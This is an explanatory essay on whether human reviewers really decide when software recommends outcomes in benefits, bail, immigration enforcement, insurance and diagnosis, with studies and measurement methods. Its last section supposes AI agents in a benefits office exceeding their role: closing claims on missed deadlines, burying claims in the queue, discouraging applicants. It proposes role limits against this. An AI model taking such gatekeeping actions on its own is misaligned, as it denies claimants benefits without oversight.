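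In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked more than 500 online workers to read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. Their predictions were still less accurate than the score alone, and they were poor at judging how accurate they or the score had been. The score also tended to raise their estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

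Those workers were not judges, and they made predictions, not decisions. In 2021 Green and Chen ran a larger experiment with 2,140 people, also without professional experience, who made both. Seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight when deciding whether to release a defendant or approve a government loan. So a score can change what people think matters in a decision, as well as what they believe about the case. If Doyle's caseworker sees a fraud score, she may focus on his honesty and think less about his back.

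Later work suggests the 2019 result was fairly typical. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

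#### Officials and stereotypes

People may also follow advice selectively, accepting it more readily when it fits a stereotype. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports tests of this in the Netherlands. In the first experiment, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, though this doesn't show that they followed either one sensibly.

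The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated that result and also tested for selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, again regardless of whether it came from a machine or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. That is plausible, but they had no data on officials from before the scandal for comparison. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from the public, and it is unclear how far it applies to officials in a country without a recent scandal.

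#### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors have more expertise than online workers, and many now consult language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

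| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole gap in diagnoses comes from the other three, where it must have been about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

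GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A better model would make such errors less often but wouldn't necessarily make doctors better at catching them. The trial's main weakness is that it had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from doctors losing correct advice rather than being misled by wrong advice.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave written cases to 457 American clinicians, who were right 73% of the time on their own. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. When the predictions came with pictures showing which parts of an X-ray the model had used, accuracy still fell by about nine points.

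Doctors also ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors scored 76%, against 74% for the rest, while GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. That finding is out of date, because AI advice did improve doctors' diagnoses in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), although doctors with AI still did not clearly beat AI alone. Anchoring is therefore only part of the problem, since doctors have failed to use good advice as well as followed bad advice.

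### The price of an override

Participants in these experiments had very little to lose by overriding the advice. In an office, a reviewer may recognise that a recommendation is wrong and still let it stand.

Pokharel and colleagues model this in *Budgeting Discretion* by giving a caseworker a limited number of overrides. Suppose she has two cases left and one override. The default choice in the next case has an even chance of being the worse one, and correcting it would then gain 10 points of welfare on average. Saving the override is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If correcting the present case would gain only 4 points, she should let the default stand. With more cases and overrides, the gain needed to justify using an override depends on how many of each she has left.

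When a caseworker should override also depends on how the gains from corrections are spread. If most corrections help a little but a few prevent a disaster, she should save her overrides for those few. If they all help about equally, she should use them early. In St. Louis's homelessness services, overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, which fits the second pattern, though staffing and intake schedules could also explain the peaks.

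Few agencies formally limit overrides, but a manager who starts asking questions after the third one in a week effectively limits them too. Poland's job centres did something similar by requiring counsellors to justify every change to a profile.

The wish to avoid blame can also work in the claimant's favour. Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared American bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that they gave judges cover, because a judge could point to the recommendation if the defendant committed a violent crime after release. A recommendation can therefore change a decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. A recommendation to refuse could give Doyle's caseworker similar cover, although Albright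 did not study benefits.

### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool shows how software can make one response to a recommendation easier than the other. It applies fixed rules, not machine learning, to the records of people who may be liable to removal from the UK and recommends the next enforcement action to consider. Managers can filter the recommendations by age and nationality, among other things, and assign them to a group of caseworkers, who accept or reject each one.

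The Home Office's *IPIC Reference Manual* (2023) covers managers' access to the version of IPIC used for preparing removals. To accept a recommendation, the user clicks "Accept" and then "Submit", which confirms that they have recorded any updates in the main case system. To reject one, they click "Reject", tick one or more reasons, explain them and click "Confirm". They should also update other systems where applicable, so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again.

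Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint from a London-based campaign group, compares this manual with the guides for other versions. One covers people refused under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in the UK if they lived there before Brexit. Another covers people on immigration bail who could report to the authorities digitally.

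| Version | Checks before a first decision | To accept | To reject | How long the decision stays on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing removals | IPIC's data and the Home Office's case systems | Two clicks, no explanation | Tick a reason, explain it, confirm | Accepted 5 days, rejected 20 days |
| EU Settlement Scheme refusals | None stated | No explanation | Choose a reason from a list, with an optional box for details | Until the next weekly batch |
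| Digital reporting | The person's details | No explanation | Choose a reason from a list | Accepted 5 days, rejected 20 days |

Privacy International calls these differences "design nudges" towards acceptance. It also objects to the time limits, because staff can change a decision only while it remains on screen. A caseworker who realises on day eight that she wrongly accepted a recommendation can no longer change it on screen, though she could still reverse a rejection.

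The extra work of rejecting a recommendation varies, though. Under the Settlement Scheme guide, a caseworker can reject one by choosing a reason from a list, which may take only a few seconds. The manual for removals also gives a good reason for asking staff to explain rejections, which is that explanations help the Home Office find faults in the rules and data. But staff who accept a wrong recommendation to save time leave no explanation, so the Home Office learns least about the errors that get through.

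Accepting a recommendation can also create more work later. A caseworker who accepts one for digital reporting must then set the person up for it herself, which could be a reason to reject it on a busy day. The manuals show which answer is quicker on the screen, but the effect on decisions depends on all the work each answer involves.

According to Privacy International, an internal evaluation of the pilot found an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. Privacy International treats this as a sign that the Home Office recognised the risk of rubber-stamping, but the higher rate could also mean that IPIC picked more suitable cases. The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" as their reason for rejection disproportionately often. The list may have lacked the right reasons, or staff may have chosen whatever let them finish quickly.

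#### The Home Office's answer and the complaint

The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It adds that after accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in the main case system to carry it out. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepted this account, relying partly on the user guides. But the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents under freedom of information law, and the ICO did not test how caseworkers review recommendations.

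Privacy International filed its complaint with the same regulator on 18 August 2025. The group argues that caseworkers have too little guidance on what to examine and how to weigh it. To detain someone lawfully, for example, an official must consider how soon removal is possible, the risk to the public and the person's vulnerabilities. Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using IPIC and a second tool, which reviews the GPS tagging of people on immigration bail.

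The tagging tool narrows the reviewer's choice further. It recommends either keeping an ankle tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker, and its forms have no standard option for ending the tracking. A quality checker can send a case back for amendment if the reviewer moves someone off an ankle tag, but only sends feedback if the reviewer keeps the tag on. A reviewer who wants to avoid having work returned will keep the tag on. The Home Office says it stopped using this tool in August 2023, but Privacy International cites a letter from May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation in one person's case.

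The ICO opened an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. The campaign group Privacy International lists no ruling on its case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC among the tools the UK was trialling or using in its immigration system.

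### 1.2 seconds per claim

Nobody has published how long IPIC's caseworkers spend on a recommendation, but reporters obtained such a figure for the American health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes PxDx, a system that compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna will cover for it. Claims that don't match go to a company doctor, who can deny them in batches.

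Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, less than one full-time doctor works in two months. At five minutes each, the claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or the work of nearly 80 full-time doctors over the same two months. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that denying 50 claims took ten seconds and that they did not open the patients' files.

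Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it covers common, low-cost tests and procedures. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. The harm is therefore different from that of a refused operation, but patients may still have to pay the bill. The lack of AI does not help Cigna much, because the doctors' signatures were meant to show that somebody had made a medical judgment.

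Cigna had designed the job so that doctors only had time to agree with the software, and better training would not have changed that. Anchoring isn't needed to explain Cigna's figures, because a doctor who doesn't open the file has no opinion for the software to influence.

### Does a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green argues that such cases expose a flaw in the usual legal remedy, which is to require human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, such as spotting a wrong recommendation. He argues that relying on them anyway makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because the agency can say that a person remains in control. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame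 the reviewer, who had little power over the system's design.

Green wants to move the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and approve or reject it. Cigna's arrangement would fail the evidence requirement if a public agency tried it, because a short test that included wrong denials would show that doctors caught almost none of them.

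The best evidence that human reviewers can resist a bad recommendation comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. A technical fault caused some of the inputs to be miscalculated, so workers sometimes saw a wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Workers' decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

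A later study of the same office found that the workers also reduced racial disparities. The gap between the shares of black and white children whose cases they chose to investigate was 9%, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), but would have been 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone. Workers told the researchers that they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm left out.

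These results contradict the strongest version of Green's first step, that people can't catch errors at all. The hotline workers had an advantage over Cigna's doctors because they had information from the caller and could look up the family's records. But having more information doesn't guarantee good overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation and who had information about defendants that the algorithm lacked. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

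The other 10% predicted misconduct before trial more accurately and more fairly than the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to striking but less relevant facts. Predicting misconduct is not all that a bail judge has to consider, but the result still complicates any rule that reserves a decision for "a person", because defendants don't choose their judge, and a judge chosen at random is far more likely to come from the 90%.

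Green's second step still holds given the evidence from Allegheny County. Researchers had the correct scores to compare with the wrong ones, so the county could show that its reviewers caught errors. An agency that has never made such a comparison has no grounds for telling the public that its reviewers are a safeguard.

### Changes that help reviewers

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice should reduce anchoring. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often and took no longer. But they agreed less whether the AI was right or wrong, so deciding first made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested similar measures in a study of 199 people and found that the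 measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so those designs may be hard to introduce in a busy office.

In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. A hospital can therefore have doctors think first and still benefit from the advice. Canada's immigration department goes further by never showing officers the triage system's analysis, but this only suits tools whose output the reviewer doesn't need.

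Explanations are a less reliable remedy than many people expect. Besides Jabbour's trial, *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A fluent paragraph about Doyle's supposed work history might persuade his caseworker without giving her any way to check it. A link to the page that mentions his brother's shop would be more useful.

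Reviewers need time to review well, but having time doesn't guarantee a good review. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people with more time were better able to reject a wrong AI answer. But the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed planted errors. An agency could reserve some of its reviewers' time for the cases where the software is least certain, but it would then need another way to catch mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

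The trial in Pakistan also shows the limits of training, since 20 hours did not protect the doctors. The course may still have helped somewhat, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Practice with real failures looks more promising than lectures about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), a laboratory study of 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience the aid's failures during training, and those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly. A benefits agency could similarly include old cases with known errors in its training and tell each caseworker afterwards which errors she missed.

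Accountability can help if reviewers answer for the quality of their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A manager who questions only overrides gives caseworkers a reason to agree with the software. She could instead review a random sample that includes cases where the caseworker agreed with the software, and treat a wrong agreement as seriously as a wrong override.

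The evidence for making agreement and disagreement equally easy is less direct. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies and found that people are considerably more likely to choose an option if it is the default. Most participants were not reviewing benefit claims, but there is little reason to think that caseworkers respond differently.

To make agreeing with a recommendation take as much effort as overriding it, a rule could require reviewers to cite one specific fact from the original file in either case. This would be better than requiring a written reason for every answer, because staff who must justify hundreds of agreements may paste in the same sentence each time, much as some Home Office visa officers used standard wording about an application's route. To accept the recommendation against Doyle, his caseworker would have to cite the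 evidence that he had worked, which would require opening the page about the two unpaid afternoons.

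## How to measure whether advice has become the decision

An agency that makes changes like these still has to check whether its reviewers make any decisions themselves. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the Dutch data protection authority suggests monitoring this rate, but only as a "starting point for further investigation".

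### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two offices each review 500 files on which the software recommends refusal. Both refuse 440 and override the other 60, so both have an override rate of 12%. Without the recommendations, reviewers would have refused 430 files in the first office but only 305 in the second. The software mostly recommends what staff in the first office would have done anyway, but it changes the result for more than a quarter of the claimants in the second.

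A low override rate can therefore mean either that the system is accurate or that the reviewer is inattentive. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate doesn't prove good oversight either. The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the advice, as it did in St. Louis when housing places became available.

An overall override rate may also obscure how often reviewers override recommendations to refuse. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager considers the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. An overall rate of 5% could mean that reviewers overrode 50 of 500 recommendations to grant and none of 500 recommendations to refuse.

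An override rate near zero is still a good reason to look further. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

### Hiding the recommendation

A better measure is the influence of the advice. This is the share of cases reviewers refuse when they see a recommendation to refuse, minus the share of comparable cases they refuse when they don't see it.

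Frank Doyle's agency could measure this with 1,000 new files on which its software recommends refusal. The agency would randomly assign each file to one of two groups and show reviewers the recommendation in only one group.

| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 500 | 500 |
| Refused | 440 | 305 |
| Granted | 60 | 195 |
| Refusal rate | 88% | 61% |

The influence is 88 − 61 = 27 percentage points. Some of that gap could be luck, because the draw may have put more weak claims in one group. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

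1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 500 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 500) ≈ 0.051

The influence is 27 points, give or take about 5. With only 50 files in each group, the margin of error would be about 16 points.

A large influence doesn't show that the advice is bad. Suppose a panel of experts rereads every file and concludes that the agency should have refused 330 people in each group. Reviewers who saw the advice refused 320 of those 330, plus 120 people who qualified. Reviewers who didn't see it refused 270 of the 330, plus 35 people who qualified. The advice prevented 50 wrongful grants and caused 85 wrongful refusals. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how much worse it is to refuse someone like Doyle than to pay someone who doesn't qualify.

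The test can also understate the advice's influence. A caseworker who has read hundreds of recommendations may be able to predict the software's recommendation for a roofer with a gap in his records, and refuse him even when it is hidden. The agency could avoid this by randomising caseworkers instead of files, so that some never see any advice, but it would then need many more caseworkers. If each caseworker handles 100 files and 5% of the variation in refusals comes from differences in how strict they are, the margin of error grows from 5 points to more than 12. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers both designs and a third in which people or offices start using the tool on different dates.

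#### Trials with real cases

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a trial in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases. This advice made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. The paper describes the trial as the first real-world one of its kind in criminal justice.

A larger trial took place in a Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to have a risk score from 1 to 20 shown to the teams or hidden from them. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The teams knew about the trial, and they consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

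The score did not change the overall rate of investigation or the rate for children with high scores, but with it the teams investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. An agency that measured only those two rates would have concluded that the score had no effect. Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, though a combined index of harm meets it. Advice can change who gets investigated without changing how many people are investigated, so an agency has to check both.

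Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two similarly accurate models to predict admission at a selective American university. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Among those, applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

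That result is only partly reassuring. The trial could not rule out an effect of about one percentage point, and because only about 4% of these applicants got in, an effect that size would raise an applicant's chance by a quarter. Lee and colleagues also note that the officers may have ignored the scores, or may have relied on them while discounting small differences. Because every officer saw a score, the trial does not measure the effect of seeing a score compared with seeing none.

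### Planting wrong recommendations

Hiding the AI's advice from reviewers shows whether it changes their decisions. An agency can test whether reviewers catch the AI's errors by giving them closed files with deliberately wrong recommendations. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists a version of this test as an option and calls it "mystery shopping".

Suppose senior staff pick 50 closed claims that the agency clearly ought to have granted, and attach a recommendation to refuse each one. Reviewers refuse 30 and grant 20, so they catch 40% of the errors. But they might have got some of those 30 wrong without any advice, so the agency gives the same files, with no recommendation, to a second group of reviewers. If the second group refuses 10, the bad advice accounts for the other 20 refusals.

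This test needs files with a clear right answer, and reviewers who don't know which files are planted, since anyone who suspects a test will read more carefully. The errors should resemble those the software makes. A closed file contains only the evidence collected at the time, so a reviewer can't ring Doyle's brother to ask about the shop.

Accidents sometimes provide the same evidence, as the faulty scores in Allegheny County did. According to Albright's 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that officials' mistakes in calculating American sentencing recommendations affected the sentences.

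### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

An agency that can't run an experiment may be able to use its old records. If software recommends refusal above a certain score, claimants just above and just below that score should be nearly alike apart from the recommendation. A jump in refusals at the threshold then suggests that the recommendation is influencing decisions.

Albright used this method on bail decisions in Kentucky. From June 2011, if a defendant's risk score was below 14, the judge received a recommendation not to require money bail. After the change, the share of defendants who were not required to post money bail was 13.7 percentage points higher just below the threshold than just above it.

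But the recommendation wasn't the only thing that changed at 14. The label that judges saw also went from "moderate" to "high", and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. In the months before June 2011, when there was no recommendation, the gap was already 6.1 points. Subtracting it leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation. Judges were lenient in only 16% of cases with a score of 14, so this is an increase of almost half. (The 2023 version of the study put it at about 40%.)

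Even 7.6 may be too high. The same reform required judges to consider the risk labels, which some may have ignored before, so part of the increase could come from the labels. The earlier gap is also based on only three months of data.

The method needs a sharp threshold, plenty of cases near it and staff who can't push a score across it. It would fail in places like the Polish job centres, where counsellors could choose answers to get the profile they wanted. It also measures influence only on cases near the threshold, so the result may not apply to Doyle if his score is far above it.

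### Time, appeals and what happens afterwards

The time reviewers spend on each file is easy to log, and very short times, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim, are strong evidence that the advice has become the decision. But an average can hide short reviews. A caseworker who spends 20 seconds on each of nine files and leaves the tenth open for 57 minutes over lunch averages six minutes a file. An agency should look at the full range of times and examine refusals separately.

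Long review times and reviewers' confidence are weak evidence that errors are being caught. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw work by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others.

Reversals on appeal help find particular faults because someone has looked at the case again, but they are a poor measure of how many refusals are wrong. If an agency refuses 1,000 people, 50 appeal and 30 win, then 60% of appeals succeed but only 3% of refusals change. The true share of wrong refusals could be almost anything from 3% upwards. *Just AI Governance* notes that people may not appeal because they don't know how or fear the consequences, and recommends checking whether a different person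 really re-examines the case. An appeal officer who reads the same summary as the caseworker may repeat the mistake.

None of these records covers people who never got a decision. To include them, an agency has to follow claimants whose cases it delayed or closed and find out whether they reapplied, lost their homes or turned out to qualify. This usually requires data from outside the agency. In Colorado, the number of new reports to child protection did not change significantly, and the improvement appeared only in hospital records.

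### Testing the whole path

Doyle's caseworker read a summary that didn't mention his work was unpaid. If the agency hides the recommendation to refuse from one group of reviewers but shows both groups the same misleading summary, they may refuse equally often. The measured influence would then be zero, even though the software had determined the result by selecting the evidence.

A fuller test starts when people apply. An agency could randomly assign 500 claimants to its usual process, in which software orders, flags and summarises their claims, and 500 to a process without the software. Six months later, it would count the outcomes for all 1,000 claimants.

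| After six months | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 300 | 340 |
| Refused | 110 | 115 |
| Closed without a decision | 60 | 25 |
| Still waiting | 30 | 20 |

With the software, 40 fewer people have received the benefit, mostly because more claims lapsed. The gap in grants is 8 percentage points, give or take about 6. Refusals are slightly lower with the software, so the agency would miss the drop in grants if it looked only at refusals. The agency could then hide the flag, the summary and the recommendation one at a time to find out which matters most.

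Queues make this harder because, if both groups wait for the same caseworkers, the software can delay people in the group that is supposed to be unaffected by it. Grimon and Mills checked for something similar and found no sign that showing scores for some families harmed others on the same day, though their estimates were imprecise. An agency that wants to test its ordering should randomise whole offices, each with its own queue.

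### Experimenting on people's claims

A trial with live cases treats some people worse than others. If the score in Colorado prevented injuries, children in the group whose scores were hidden went without that protection for up to 17 months. The justification is that nobody knew beforehand whether the score would help, and it became available for every family when the trial ended.

That justification doesn't cover deliberately showing officials worse information about someone. Lee and colleagues consider this ethically impermissible, so they used two models of similar accuracy. Even so, they acknowledge that applicants who got the less favourable score faced a real consequence. For the same reason, planted errors should be used only in closed files, or in live files where a supervisor stops the decision before it takes effect.

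Hiding a recommendation to refuse is easier to defend when the software is already in use, because claimants in the other group get the treatment they would have got anyway. The agency can protect them further by having a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the recommendation, read each file before it sends out the 440 refusals in the worked test. A senior colleague could settle any disagreement, but the measurement would still use the first reviewer's answer. At 20 minutes a file, the second reviews would take about 147 hours, which is a modest amount of time to spend finding out whether the agency is refusing people because the software recommended it.

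### How much influence is too much?

No law sets a numerical threshold for when advice has become the decision. The EU's highest court did not define how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. The ICO's draft UK guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), rules out relying on occasional spot checks but gives no figure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human made a decision, so claimants can't establish this themselves, and only the agency can run most of these tests.

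A single limit in percentage points would also be too lenient on the offices that refuse the most files. Suppose reviewers refuse 90% of files without the advice and 98% with it. The influence is only 8 points, but eight of every ten people who would have received the benefit lose it. In the worked test, the influence is 27 points and the advice removes 27 of every 39 grants, or about 69%. The office with the smaller influence in points loses a larger share of its grants, so an agency should publish both figures.

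The agency should also choose its limits before it runs the test, because once it has the results it could always pick a number that its system passes. It might decide that if the influence is above 10 points even at the low end of the margin of error, it will treat the recommendation as a decision and give claimants the rights that follow. The right limit is a judgment about how much influence software should have, and another agency might reasonably choose five points.

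## Writing role limits for AI agents, and whether agents keep to them

An agency can measure how much a recommendation sways its caseworkers, but AI agents do more than recommend. They are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as changing a record or sending a letter. If the agency handling Frank Doyle's claim connects an agent to its case system, the agent may be able to ask him for documents, set a deadline for his reply, move his claim down the queue and close the file. It could do all of this before a caseworker looks at the claim, which may leave her with nothing to decide.

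An agency needs a role limit to keep an AI agent out of gatekeeping decisions. A role limit is a rule that states which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may not take at all.

### When the adviser can act

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes a recommendation from a decision, and a decision from its execution. An agent can execute steps that nobody at the agency thinks of as decisions, including some that have the effect of a refusal.

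Each request for documents loses some eligible claimants, as repeated Medicaid checks do. If 5% of claimants miss any given letter, a single letter listing every document loses 5% of them. If the requests are instead spread over five letters in a month, about 23% miss at least one, even though each letter may be reasonable on its own.

Deadlines also do more damage when letters take no effort to send. A caseworker who writes to 15 people a day will hesitate to ask for a document she doesn't need, and she may remember that one of them is in hospital. An agent can write to 2,000 people overnight. If a tenth of them don't reply in time and the system closes unanswered claims, 200 claims end without being counted as refusals.

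An agent can also reorder the queue whenever a new claim arrives. A claim that starts in the middle may then keep slipping back for months, although no single move would look harmful to a reviewer.

A refusal is hardest to detect when it happens before there is a claim. If Doyle asks on the agency's website whether he should apply, and the agent replies that people who have done some work since their injury usually don't qualify, he may leave without applying. If he does, the agency has no file on him, so he can't appeal and doesn't affect its override rate. Even a trial that followed every claimant for six months would miss him, because he never filed a claim.

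Most of these hidden refusals can be identified by asking what will happen to the claim if nobody at the agency does anything more. If the claim will end, the role limit should treat the step that led there as a refusal, whatever the case system calls it. For example, a letter asking for bank statements counts as a refusal if the claim lapses without a reply, but not if it stays open. This test misses claims placed low in a queue, because they stay open.

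### A queue that rejects nobody

*AllotNet*'s rule that a system may build a queue but "may not reject anyone on its own" has this gap. The reasoning behind the rule is sound. Technology can change aid work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but should change it slowly where a mistake means someone loses their aid. *AllotNet* proposes that software rank households and plan within a fixed budget, while a person judges the cases, sets the weights of the ranking criteria, and can veto plans or ask why a household ranks where it does.

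With a fixed budget, though, a household low enough in the queue gets no aid. *AllotNet* cites Novissi, a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In its rural evaluation, 47% of the households it selected were among the poorest, and it reached 47% of the poorest. In a district of 1,000 households, the programme would select 290, of which about 136 would be among the 290 poorest. The other 154 of the poorest would get nothing. If equally accurate software only ranked the households, and staff paid them from the top until the money ran out, the same 154 would get nothing, even though the software had not rejected them.

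Togo still had reason to use the software. The country lacked the social registry that a more accurate method needed, and the geographic options open to the government would have missed 55% to 67% of the poorest, compared with Novissi's 53%.

A better rule would cover the order of the queue as well as rejections. *AllotNet* already has a person set the weights. An agency could also require a caseworker to open any claim that has waited 60 days, whatever its rank, and let applicants find out their place in the queue. These changes wouldn't increase the budget, so the agency would also have to tell people when the money has run out, instead of leaving them in a queue that no longer moves. Nobody yet knows how reviewers would treat claims at the bottom of an *AllotNet* queue, because the model has trained only on an invented population.

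### A sample role limit for a benefits office

Doyle's agency might adopt the role limit below. The third column covers steps that the agent prepares and a caseworker releases. The fourth covers steps that a caseworker has to start herself, because a finished proposal that needs only a click is too easy to agree to.

| Task | The agent may do alone | Needs a caseworker's approval | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
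| Reading the file | Sort documents, extract dates, link each fact to its page | Correct a date or amount that the claimant entered | Hide or delete a document |
| Asking for evidence | Search records the agency already holds, send a reminder | Send a request, with every item in one letter | Ask again for something the claimant has already sent |
| Deadlines | Extend one | Set one, with at least 28 days to reply | Shorten one, or end a claim because one has passed |
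| The queue | Move a claim up on a published ground, such as an eviction notice | Move a claim down | Change the ranking rules |
| Doubts about a claim | Point out that two documents conflict | Mark the claim for investigation | Pause or reduce a payment |
| The outcome | List the evidence on each condition for the benefit | Grant the claim | Refuse, close or withdraw the claim |
| Applicants' questions | Explain the rules, send the form, report progress | Give a view on whether a particular person qualifies | Advise anyone not to apply or to withdraw |

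The agent can extend a deadline on its own because a mistake delays the agency only a little, whereas a shortened deadline can make a claimant lose the benefit. Moving a claim up the queue delays others, so the agency should publish the grounds for doing so and count how often the agent uses them. An agency that prefers automation that can approve claims but not refuse them could let the agent grant simple claims on its own, if its contract with the model's developer allows this.

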